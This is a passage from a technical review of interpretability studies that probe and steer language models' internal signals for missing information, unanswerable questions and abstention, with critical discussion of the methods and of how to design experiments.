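| Mathematics or MuSiQue | The other of the two | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware | SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

The mathematics result is good evidence that the signal isn't specific to one dataset, because different researchers made the two datasets and only SUM uses competition problems.

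Transfer between mathematics and reading is much less stable. Kamiński and colleagues first used four datasets and probed each model at the layer where probes did best on average within those datasets. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ changed the best layer in three of the six models (from 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B, for example), and the lowest score between mathematics and SQuAD fell from 0.66 to 0.38. The two kinds of gap may therefore look alike at one layer and different at another. A probe that scores 0.17 ranks 83% of pairs the wrong way round, so a score that low doesn't mean that the activations lack the information.

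Before running the first transfer test, the researchers decided to call the kinds of question separate if the average AUROC between datasets was 0.65 or less, or at least 0.20 below the average within datasets. Four of the six models met this criterion, and all six did when the researchers chose the layer using only the dataset the probe was trained on. But an average over all pairings doesn't show which kinds differ, and SelfAware, the dataset that transferred worst to SUM, has a serious flaw.

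### Why word counts score 0.94 on one dataset and 0.24 on another

On SelfAware, the word-count baseline had an AUROC of 0.94. SelfAware combines answerable questions from collections of factual questions with unanswerable ones written separately, so the two groups differ in style as well as answerability. For example, the unanswerable question "Did we invent math or discover it?" doesn't sound like a quiz question. KUQ has the same flaw, and a word-count classifier trained on either set scored 0.89–0.91 on the other.

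On SUM, the same kind of classifier scored 0.24. The two versions of each matched pair in SUM share nearly all their words, so vocabulary should be of little help in telling them apart. That would explain a score near 0.5 but not one far below it.

The likely reason is how the researchers split the data. They kept all the messages of a conversation together when splitting their dialogue data, but they mention no such rule for matched pairs. If they assigned the problems at random to five parts, a test problem's partner would be in the training data about four times in five. For example, if the training data contain the solvable version of a problem about a blackboard, the classifier would learn to associate "blackboard" with solvable problems and give the unsolvable version in the test data a low score. If the versions were swapped, it would give the solvable one a high score. These systematic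 errors would push the AUROC below chance.

The probes beat the baseline by 0.44 to 0.72 on the mathematics and reading sets, but if the split lowered the baseline's score on SUM, part of the lead there would come from the split. The split gives no reason to doubt the probes' own high scores, because it would also have lowered the score of a probe that relied on the topic. Keeping each pair together would give a fairer baseline and show how much words such as "some" reveal.

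A stricter control uses requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes at the end of the prompt to predict what a request requires, including whether the necessary information is already available or must come from an outside source. They then wrote 220 misleading requests. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the model needs to check live inventory, but the answer is in the text. On these requests, the probes for all four models beat the best text-only baseline by 20 to 24 percentage points.

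Choo and colleagues also count a fact as available if the model knows it from training, so this result doesn't isolate missing information. But the method would suit word problems well. A test set could include solvable problems full of words such as "some" and "unknown", and underdetermined ones that state many exact numbers.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Probes trained on SelfAware did no better than chance on SUM, perhaps because models represent the two kinds of question separately. The probes may instead have learned to recognise quiz questions, which would not help with mathematics. Kamiński and colleagues tried several ways to distinguish these explanations.

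One approach was to remove the effect of wording. For each number in an activation, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts it from the text's word counts, then subtracted the prediction. If the word "invent" typically raises one number by 0.3, for example, the subtraction removes that 0.3. What remained still separated SelfAware's two groups with an AUROC of 0.81–0.92, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the original probes' performance. The table shows how well probes then transferred to SUM, and how the choice of layer affected transfer from KUQ.

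| Model | SelfAware to SUM | Same, wording removed | KUQ to SUM, layer chosen on six datasets | KUQ to SUM, layer chosen on four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

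In three models, removing the effect of wording raised transfer from near chance to 0.77–0.80, about the level of the weakest transfer between the two mathematics sets. Most of the apparent separation in those models therefore came from differences in wording. In Granite, transfer from SelfAware stayed close to chance, but using a different layer raised transfer from KUQ to 0.71.

The researchers also computed a direction for each dataset by subtracting the average activation for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. In all six models, the SelfAware direction was 5 to 16 degrees further from the mathematics and reading directions than those two were from each other.

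However, angles depend on the units, as the minimum-norm split of the £10 bill depended on whether Ben's share was in pounds or pence. The directions (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 45 degrees apart. If the second number usually varies ten times as much as the first, we might divide it by ten to make them comparable. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, 0) are then less than 6 degrees apart. Whitening makes this kind of adjustment to the whole activation, so that it varies equally in every direction. After whitening, the extra distance was no longer reliable in any model, and in three models the difference was reliably reversed. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the question is unresolved.

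Probes trained on reading questions give a more favourable result. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) derived directions from four reading datasets, again by subtracting averages, and used them to classify SelfAware's questions. The F1 scores were 46–57 with the original thresholds and 71–79 with thresholds reset for SelfAware. On CREPE, which includes some questions with false assumptions, the scores were only 59–62 even with reset thresholds.

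This could mean that missing passages and unanswerable questions share an internal state. It could also mean that the direction represents readiness to abstain, which may be much the same whatever the reason for abstaining. The prompts told the models to say when a question was unanswerable, and Lavi and colleagues picked the direction that most increased the probability of starting the reply with "unanswerable".

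### Features that nobody labelled

A probe finds whatever direction best fits the labels it receives. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for common patterns in a model's activations without any labels. It approximates each activation h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, and d₁, d₂ and so on are directions that the autoencoder learns once and uses for every text. The features f₁, f₂ and so on are amounts that change from text to text, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one text. If missing information is a distinct state, one feature might be nonzero whenever a fact is missing.

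Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, used autoencoders with about 131,000 directions to look for features in Gemma 2 that predict whether a question is answerable. They selected the features that did this best on 2,000 SQuAD questions and trained an ordinary probe on the same questions. On new SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80% accurate and the probe about 90%. The researchers then tested both on other datasets.

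| Dataset | An unanswerable example | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | n = 17 and u = 38; find n × t | The probe and several features did well |
| IDK (short passages) | The text mentions an arrest but not where it happened | A few features matched the probe |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | A passage taken from a similar question | Poor |
| Celebrities | The age of Tania Scott, an unfamiliar name | The probe did badly, a few features did well |

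The equations most resemble underdetermined word problems, and transfer from SQuAD to them was good. However, a detector could succeed on the equations just by checking whether the letter t appears earlier, and results were considerably worse at layer 20.

The probe's failure on celebrities doesn't count against it, because a probe specific to missing information should fail there. The answerable version of that question names Gerard Butler, whose age isn't in the text either, so the two versions differ only in what the model knows. The failure on BoolQ is more damaging because, as in SQuAD, the unanswerable questions come with passages that don't contain the answer.

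Heindrich and colleagues also found features at layer 20 that worked well on BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD hadn't picked them. Combining several features helped on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. The model may have several narrow signals instead of a general one. Another possibility, which the paper raises, is that the autoencoder splits one concept into many features, in which case the fragmentation comes from the method.

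### Three languages

A signal that persisted when the problems were translated couldn't depend on particular English words. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, had a model translate *ReliableMath* into French and Greek and trained probes on six models' activations. They compared a separate probe for each language with a single probe trained on all the languages. Across 16 combinations of model and language, the shared probe was significantly better in ten and never significantly worse.

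One direction can therefore work for all three languages, but this doesn't quite show transfer, because the shared probe was trained on examples in every language it was tested on. It also had two or three times as much training data, which may explain its advantage. Training on English alone and testing on Greek would be a stricter test. Symbols and numbers stayed the same in translation, so a shortcut based on them would still work across languages.

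The activations came from the written solutions, so they don't show what was present before the model began solving. The label covers contradictory problems as well as those with a missing fact, and the paper doesn't always distinguish the two. For example, it describes a town of 1,000 residents in which "each of the 900 residents" owns a bag of sweets, and calls the problem both contradictory and underdetermined.

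### From single questions to conversations

Conversations are a natural way to test whether a probe tracks missing information, because the user supplies the missing facts one by one. Kamiński and colleagues prepared 423 conversations like the one about muffins. After each message, the task counts as underdetermined if the user has not yet supplied every necessary fact. This gave 1,661 labelled points, and they applied probes trained on single questions at each one.

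At middle and late layers, where these probes work best on single questions, the AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models tested. The first one or two layers did better, with best scores of 0.77 to 0.85, but activations there still largely reflect the words themselves. In 74–98% of conversations, the probes indicated too early, typically by one or two messages, that the model had enough information.

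The model's own earlier replies may be part of the difficulty, since single questions don't contain any. Removing the replies from Granite's input raised its best score only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.83, and the probe's best layers were still the early ones.

Probes trained on conversations scored about 0.93. But the task is more likely to be complete later in a conversation, and a formula based only on how far through the conversation each message comes also scores 0.93. The researchers therefore compared messages with the same number, such as all the second messages. The probes then averaged 0.79 to 0.81, depending on the model, and a word-count classifier given only the user's messages scored 0.79.

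So the conversation probes provide no evidence that the models track anything beyond the user's words. They don't rule it out either, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. Conversations with misleading wording, like the requests that Choo and colleagues wrote, could show whether the two classifiers work differently.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons to abstain in Qwen3-4B, using 64 matched pairs for each:

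- **Ambiguity:** "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because there is more than one film of that name. The clear version adds "2006".
- **Ignorance:** A question about who wrote a made-up novel, paired with the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*.
- **Harm:** A request for help with picking a lock, paired with one for help with planning meals.

For each reason, they subtracted the average activations to get a direction, then measured the cosine similarity between directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For the most effective directions, the similarity was 0.16 between ambiguity and ignorance, 0.19 between ignorance and harm, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm.

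Two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space would typically score within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but probably real. It could still be an artifact, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated differences look alike. If the overlap is real, the model may have a weak general signal for abstaining and a larger signal specific to each reason.

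None of the three directions represents a missing fact in the sense used here. The ambiguity direction comes closest, but it also separated its two groups least clearly. That could be because its pairs differ so little, often by a single word, whereas the other pairs swap one subject for another. A direction for ignorance might partly reflect the difference between made-up and familiar names.

*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (Regneri, Scheller and Laue, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models treat ambiguous and general words differently. The researchers replaced each of several pairs of words with one invented word in recipes and children's stories, then trained small models from scratch on the altered text. "Structalade" was ambiguous because it stood for "structure" or "marmalade", while "papango", which stood for "papaya" or "mango", was only general.

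When a sentence made clear which meaning of an ambiguous word applied, the activations in the middle layers moved towards that meaning. For general words, they hardly moved. The models seem to settle on one meaning of an ambiguous word but not to make a general word more specific. However, "papaya" and "mango" already have similar activations, so there was little room for movement. A general word also differs from a missing fact, because a recipe that calls for fruit may work with papaya or mango, but James's weekly distance can't be worked out without the length of a sprint.

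### Difficulty

A model's activations also carry information about how hard a problem is and whether the model will solve it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe at the last token of the prompt predicts whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone.

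A probe that only predicts failure would detect most underdetermined problems, because a model can't give the correct number for them. Suppose a test contains 100 underdetermined problems and 100 solvable ones, of which 20 are very hard. The probe gives every underdetermined or very hard problem the same high score and all the others the same low score. It ranks an underdetermined problem above a solvable one in 80% of pairs and ties in the other 20%. Since ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, even though it can't distinguish a missing fact from a hard calculation.

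Matched pairs don't fully rule out the possibility that the signal reflects difficulty. They ensure that the two groups have the same topics and began with the same difficulty, but deleting a fact can itself make a problem look harder. Transfer from competition problems to school problems doesn't rule out a difficulty signal either, because AUROC compares problems only within the dataset being tested.

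Studies that predict a model's success from its activations have a similar weakness. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), most of them don't control for problem difficulty, so a probe that seems to detect that a particular attempt is going wrong may only be detecting a hard problem.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes how difficult a problem is for people from how often the model solves it. Probes could predict both before the model wrote anything, but human difficulty was easier to predict. When gpt-oss reasoned for longer, its success became harder to predict in advance, while human difficulty remained about as easy to predict.

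If answerability probes only predicted the model's success, we might expect them to do poorly on reasoning models too. But Kamiński and colleagues' prompt-end probes did well on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This is weak evidence that answerability and expected success are different signals, because it comes from a different model and different problems, and the probes might still be detecting how hard the problems are for humans.

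A better test would match problems on the model's success rate. A researcher could give the model each solvable problem ten times, keep the problems it never solves, and see whether the probe still scores underdetermined problems higher.

### Missing or contradictory facts

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) comes close to comparing contradictory and underdetermined cases. Lee asked Gemma 3 4B to classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. A probe at the end of the prompt separated the coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 79%. Word-based classifiers stayed near 50%.

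Contradictory and underdetermined statements were mixed together in a two-dimensional plot of the activations. But the plot shows only the directions in which activations vary most, and Lee didn't train a probe to distinguish the two groups. "Underdetermined" also has a different meaning here. One example asks whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, which is an open philosophical question rather than a problem with a missing fact. There were only 12 underdetermined statements, from three original examples.

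No published study seems to have tested whether a probe can tell missing facts from contradictory ones in mathematics problems. Xiros and colleagues had suitable data, because *ReliableMath* records which unsolvable problems have a condition removed and which have a contradiction added, but they combined the two types and reported no separate results. Kirichenko and colleagues group the datasets in *AbstentionBench* by the reason for abstaining, but they note that the groups can overlap.

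A test could use several versions of each problem. Each version below asks for the area of a rectangle. The versions with missing or contradictory information are adapted from *MathDebugger* (2025), a study of errors in mathematical data.

| Version | Facts given | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The length is twice the width, which is 5 metres | 50 m² |
| Missing fact | The length is twice the width | Undetermined |
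| Contradictory | The length is 10 metres, the width 5 and the perimeter 50 | None, as the perimeter would be 30 |
| Harder | The length is twice the width, and the diagonal is 25 metres | 250 m² |
| Outside knowledge | The length is twice the width, which equals the length of Southend Pier | Fixed, but the reader must know the pier's length |
| Odd wording | The width is some number of metres, that number being 5, and the length is twice the width | 50 m² |

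The researcher would write many such sets on different subjects, check which harder versions the model struggles with, and keep all versions of a problem on the same side of the training/test split. She would train one probe, applied at the end of the prompt, to separate complete problems from those with a missing fact, then apply it unchanged to the other four versions. If the probe gave them all low scores, neither difficulty nor a general sense that something is wrong could explain its success.

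High scores on the contradictory versions would be harder to interpret, because a probe trained only on complete and incomplete problems could rely on a feature that incomplete and contradictory problems share. She would therefore train a second probe to distinguish missing facts from contradictions and test it on new subjects. If it succeeded, the model would represent the two defects differently, even though the first probe did not separate them.

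She would need to control for length in particular. Removing a condition usually shortens a problem, while adding a contradiction often lengthens it, so the second probe could succeed by estimating length. She could add irrelevant facts to the shorter version, or subtract the part of each activation that length predicts, as the study of programming tasks did. She could run a first version of this experiment with the labels in *ReliableMath*, without writing any new problems, but the same precautions would apply.

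## Whether the signal controls the answer

Even if a probe responded only to missing information, the model might not use what the probe reads. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The later layers compute the reply from the first and don't use the second, which is high only when a fact is missing. A probe could score perfectly by reading the second number, while the model kept making up the missing facts. *Representation Without Control* (2026) uses the word "epiphenomenal" for information that is present in the activations but doesn't affect the output.

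To test whether the signal controls the answer, researchers change the activation and check whether the reply changes. Slobodkin and colleagues erased a signal, which made Flan-UL2 worse at rejecting unanswerable questions. Most later studies strengthen the signal instead.

### Adding a direction

Xiros and colleagues write the change as

h′ = h + m·α·w

Here h is the activation at one layer and token, and h′ is what the later layers receive in its place. The direction w has length 1, α is the average length of the activations at that layer, and the researcher varies the multiplier m. With m = 0.4, for example, the added vector is 40% as long as the average activation.

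Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and α is also 5. If w = (0.6, −0.8) and m = 0.4, she adds 2w = (1.2, −1.6) and gets h′ = (4.2, 2.4). For a probe with weights w and no constant, this raises the score from w·h = −1.4 to w·h′ = 0.6, and the probability from 0.20 to 0.65.

Adding the vector raises the probe's total by exactly m·α because w·w = 1, regardless of how the model uses the direction. A change in the probe's reading at that layer therefore shows only that the researcher added the vector. Evidence that the signal controls the answer has to come from the model's reply.

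A changed reply can also be misleading, because steering a model strongly enough in any direction will disrupt it. Careful experimenters compare the effect with that of steering by the same amount in a random direction. They also steer the model on solvable problems to see what else changes.

### What the model says and what a probe can read

Xiros and colleagues compared a solvability probe, which predicts whether a problem has a solution, with a verdict probe, which predicts whether the reply treats the problem as unsolvable. They adapted this design from *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), which compared the correct option with the option the model chose.

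The verdict probe did better in all seven models, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.94. The two directions overlap but are clearly different, with a cosine similarity of 0.26 to 0.65 (angles of about 75 to 50 degrees). Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a sharper split for a related pair of properties. The direction for a model's calibration was perpendicular to the direction for its stated confidence.

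Two probes trained for the same label on different problems would not match perfectly, so a cosine below 1 is partly noise. Xiros and colleagues don't report the cosine between two such probes, so we can't tell how much of the angle reflects a real difference.

They also tested how hints affect the two probes. The strongest hint they used on both solvable and unsolvable problems was that the problem was very likely unsolvable. The table shows how often this hint changed each probe's prediction on unsolvable problems, compared with a plain request to solve the problem. For the reasoning models, the figures come from the final reply.

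| Model | Cosine | Only the verdict probe changed | Only the solvability probe changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 36% | 13% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 37% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.38 | 55% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.47 | 30% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 0.50 | 44% | 8% | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.61 | 40% | 10% | 16% |
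| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.65 | 27% | 10% | 12% |

As the hints got stronger, every model abstained more often on unsolvable problems, while false abstention on solvable ones stayed low. Xiros and colleagues conclude that hints mainly change a model's output about solvability, not its internal understanding. However, adding the last two columns shows that the solvability probe's prediction changed in 15% to 30% of cases.

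The way they trained the probes also favours their conclusion. A problem has the same solvability label under every prompt, so the solvability probe is trained to give the same output whatever the prompt, whereas the verdict label changes whenever a hint changes the reply. The training also favours their finding that fabricated and correct replies to unsolvable problems differ more on the verdict probe than on the solvability probe. All of those problems have the same solvability label, but the verdict probe was trained to distinguish fabricating from abstaining, which is the correct reply.

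### Available information is not belief

The solvability probe was trained on the dataset's labels, so it shows what information is available, not what the model has concluded. Xiros and colleagues nevertheless call this information "knowledge".

In one of the paper's examples, a problem asks for the number of license plates with two different letters and two different digits, but adds that the two letters must be the same. Llama 3.1 8B multiplies 26 × 1 × 10 × 9 to get 2,340, halves it and answers 1,170. The solvability probe's score is +0.72 and the verdict probe's is −2.59. Xiros and colleagues present this as a case where the model recognises internally that the problem is unsolvable but fails to say so.

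If these scores are the totals before the sigmoid, they correspond to probabilities of 0.67 and 0.07 that a problem is unsolvable. But 81% of the solvability probe's training data came from unsolvable problems, so a probe that had learned nothing would give every problem a probability of 0.81, unless the researchers gave the two groups equal weight, which they don't mention. Because 0.67 is below that baseline, it is weak evidence that the problem is solvable.

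Zoumpoulidi and colleagues used a similar solvability probe to test whether language affects how often the probe agrees with the model's verdict. They counted agreement across both solvable and unsolvable problems and across two prompts.

| Model | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.2% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.2% | 61.5% | 62.6% |
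| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4% | 52.9% | 49.8% |

The first three models, which are more multilingual, agreed with the probe slightly less often in English, but the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen3-4B. Llama agreed with it significantly more often in English. The paper calls the agreement rate "faithfulness", but the rate also falls when the probe is wrong and the model is right.

Agreement between the probe and the model's answers can also rise without a closer connection between them. Suppose the probe labels 80% of unsolvable problems correctly and the model abstains on 25% of them, independently of the probe. They agree in 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 35% of cases. If a new prompt raises abstention to 70%, still independently of the probe, agreement rises to 62%. In the study, a prompt that allowed models to answer "unsolvable" raised Gemma's agreement on unsolvable English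 problems from 27% to 76%. Much of that increase could have come from more frequent abstention.

### Steering on mathematics problems

Xiros and colleagues steered four models on 280 unsolvable and 280 solvable problems. They added a vector for the solvability direction, the verdict direction or a combination of the two as the model wrote its reply.

In Qwen3-4B Instruct, steering raised abstention on both kinds of problem. The model normally abstained on about 1% of the solvable problems. With strong steering along the verdict or combined direction, it abstained on roughly 60% to 80% of them. Steering affected Qwen3-30B Instruct similarly.

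This is a serious failure for a model meant to be useful, but it is closer to what we would expect from a test of cause and effect. If the direction represents "something is missing" and the model uses it, then adding it to the complete James problem should make the model behave as if the sprint length were absent. A direction that meant only "stop and decline" would have the same effect, so we would need to read the steered replies to tell the two apart. If the model asked for the sprint length, which the problem already gives, that would be better evidence of a signal for missing information than if it only wrote "unsolvable".

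The researchers then added a gate that applied the vector only at tokens where the solvability probe gave a probability above 0.5. This brought abstention on solvable problems back down while still increasing it on unsolvable ones. The combined direction worked best in the 4-billion-parameter model, and the solvability direction alone worked best in the larger one.

The gate makes the method more practical but weaker as evidence about the model. The solvability probe, which the researchers trained on the true labels, now determines which problems to steer, so any intervention that made the model abstain would look selective.

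*Dr. No* (2026) also includes an optional gate. The paper's method strengthens sparse-autoencoder features associated with abstaining, weakens those associated with answering, or does both. On three mathematics subsets of *AbstentionBench*, Qwen3.5-2B balanced solving answerable problems and abstaining on unanswerable ones better with this method than with the others compared.

In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering moved the probes' readings as intended but didn't measurably change the abstention rate at any strength, with or without the gate. Xiros and colleagues conclude that these two models don't rely on the two directions to decide whether to abstain.

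For the solvability direction, that would mean the information is readable but the model doesn't use it. The verdict direction's failure is more surprising, since the verdict probe predicts abstention well. This may be because the probe partly detects what the model has already written, and adding a record of those words wouldn't necessarily make the model write them.

### A direction chosen for its effect

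Lavi and colleagues first looked for a direction that changes the reply, then checked whether it also classifies questions. They prompted the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer.

They took the difference between the average activations for unanswerable and answerable questions at each layer and each of the last few prompt positions. They then added each of these candidate directions in turn and computed

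score = average of log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the reply starts with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". They kept the direction with the highest score, which always came from near the middle of the model.

With the strongest positive push, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones, averaged across datasets. With an equally strong negative push, those rates fell to 19.4% and 2.0%. This is strong evidence that the direction affects whether the models abstain.

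The steering result is weaker evidence that the direction represents missing information. A strong positive push made the models abstain almost regardless of the passage, which would also happen if the direction represented a general readiness to abstain. With the negative push, the models still abstained more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so some information about answerability seems to have affected the reply without going through this direction.

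*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) gives an example of steering that affects abstention and little else. In tests of social bias, a steering direction switched the model's answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of ambiguous questions, where "unknown" was correct, and on 20.8% of questions whose context settled the answer. On questions about religion with sufficient context, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 8.4%.

A direction could also work trivially, by directly raising the score of the token "un". In the study of multiple-choice questions, a check for this effect showed that the changed directions were at 65 to 70 degrees to those that determine the scores of the answer letters, so the intervention was probably acting on something earlier in the computation. Lavi and colleagues used middle layers, which is weak evidence that their direction also acts on something earlier.

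### Steering a model's expected success

Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, reported that steering a "solvability belief" made no difference to the final answer. Their problems all had answers, and they labelled a problem "unsolved" if the model had got it wrong. Lavi and colleagues used "solvability" to mean something else, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

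Researchers took 423 solved and 423 unsolved problems, matched for length, and trained probes on Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. At the last token of the prompt, the probes predicted success with about 74% accuracy. The researchers then added the probe's direction to the model's activations at that token and counted correct answers.

| Task | Probe's estimate of success | Correct before steering | Correct after steering |
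|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics, steered towards "solved" | 0.04 → 0.97 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Logic puzzles, steered towards "solved" | 0.11 → 0.95 | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| Hard mathematics, steered towards "unsolved" | 0.94 → 0.05 | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| Logic puzzles, steered towards "unsolved" | 0.91 → 0.08 | 89.5% | 89.7% |

Programming and planning tasks gave the same result. Sanyal and colleagues say the large shift in the probe's estimate proves that they had taken control of the model's belief. But if the probe read the activation they had just changed, the estimate had to shift as a matter of arithmetic.

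The first two rows are unsurprising even if the model does use the signal, because expecting to succeed doesn't give a model a method it lacks. The last two rows are more informative. If a low expectation of success made these models give up, accuracy should have fallen, and it didn't. So this direction doesn't seem to make the models abstain on ordinary problems. The experiment can't show what a signal for missing information would do, because none of its problems lacked information.

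### What could reconcile the results

The three steering experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Xiros and colleagues | Lavi and colleagues | Sanyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mathematics, some with missing or contradictory facts | Questions about a passage | Mathematics, logic, code and planning, all with answers |
| Direction | A probe's weights | Difference between averages, chosen by its effect | A probe's weights |
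| Where they added it | Throughout the reply | One token at the end of the prompt | The last token of the prompt |
| What they measured | Abstention | Abstention | Correct answers |
| Result | An effect in Qwen, none in Gemma or Llama | A large effect in Gemma and Llama | No effect |

Lavi and colleagues got large effects in earlier Gemma and Llama models, so these families probably have a direction that controls abstention. Xiros and colleagues may have steered along the wrong direction for the models they tested.

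A probe's weights can be a poor choice for steering even when the probe is accurate. Suppose the first number in an activation is a missing-fact signal plus the problem's length, and the second is the length alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). But if problems with and without a missing fact have the same average length, the difference between their average activations points along (1, 0). Steering along (1, 0) strengthens only the missing-fact signal, while steering along (1, −1) also lowers the length value passed to later layers.

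*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* gives the general formula. Under standard assumptions, the best linear probe is

w = Σ⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the difference between the two averages and Σ describes how the activation's numbers vary together within each group. The two directions coincide if the numbers vary independently and by equal amounts, which is rarely true of a language model.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found a large difference between two ways of steering Llama 3.1 70B away from tool use. A probe separated headings that introduce code from headings that introduce reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering along the probe's weights left an average tool-use score of 1.235. Steering along the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of heading, with a vector of the same length, lowered the score to 0.235.

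The difference between averages isn't always the better direction to use. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B between conflicting instructions. The difference between averages separated the cases best, but it reached only 0.156 on the measure of control and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four separate probes scored above 0.65 in six of eight tests. So neither method is reliable, and a direction's accuracy as a classifier is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output.

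The form of the reply probably matters too. Lavi and colleagues needed to change only the next token, because their prompt had told the model to say "unanswerable". In a long mathematical solution, an intervention at the end of the prompt has to keep affecting the output for hundreds of further steps, while the model can still attend to the unaltered parts of the problem.

The strength of the push is also hard to compare between studies. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* scales each push to change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount. This is fairer than making the pushes equal in length, but according to the paper, pushes matched this way could still disrupt a particular task to different degrees.

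An experiment to settle whether the signal controls the answer would use one model and one set of matched mathematics problems. It would compare a probe's weights, the difference between averages, and random directions, and record both whether the model abstained and what it said was missing. It should also weaken the signal on underdetermined problems and check whether the model starts to fabricate.

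### Interrupting the model when the probe reacts

An outside system can use a signal even if it doesn't affect the model's answer. Liu and colleagues used a probe to monitor reasoning traces on SUM. After each segment of reasoning, the probe estimated the probability that the question was unanswerable. If the estimate exceeded 0.6, the system inserted an instruction into the trace and cut the reasoning short. The instruction told the model that information might be missing, that it must not make assumptions, and that it must answer "I don't know" if its reasoning depended on anything unstated.

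| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | With monitoring | Solved answerable questions | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

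The gains are large, and accuracy on answerable questions drops only a little. Most of the new abstentions came with a correct explanation. The 7-billion-parameter model gave a correct explanation for 61.9% of unanswerable questions, up from 19.4%.

Both the early stop and the instruction mattered. With the early stop alone, that model abstained on only 43.5% of the unanswerable questions, and its invented answers rose from 25.0% to 35.2%. A model that has to stop early often guesses if it isn't reminded that it may abstain. With the instruction alone, the model abstained on 49.7%.

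The probe was usually a better trigger for intervening than the model's own words. Liu and colleagues tried intervening if the model said "I don't know" when asked for an immediate answer. The 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 41.6% of the unanswerable questions with this trigger and 73.9% with the probe. On the easier UMWP problems, Qwen3-8B abstained more often with the verbal trigger (91.3% versus 87.3%) but solved fewer of the answerable problems.

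This is good evidence that the activations contain useful information missing from the model's interim answers. Because the model responds to an inserted instruction in plain English, the result isn't evidence that the signal itself controls the reply. Liu and colleagues also don't report inserting the same strict instruction into every trace, so we can't tell how much the probe's selectivity contributed.

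### Letting a probe decide when to answer

Kamiński and colleagues compared a probe with a simple instruction, and the instruction worked better. Their system read the probe at the end of the prompt and replaced the model's reply with a fixed abstention whenever the estimated probability that information was missing reached 0.5. They tested each probe on kinds of question it hadn't been trained on.

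Across four models and 2,368 single questions, the unmodified models responded correctly 32% to 43% of the time, counting abstention as the correct response to an unanswerable question. With the probe, the rate rose to 52% to 61%, an improvement of 15 to 21 percentage points. A one-line prompt asking the models to abstain when necessary did better still, at 58% to 66%.

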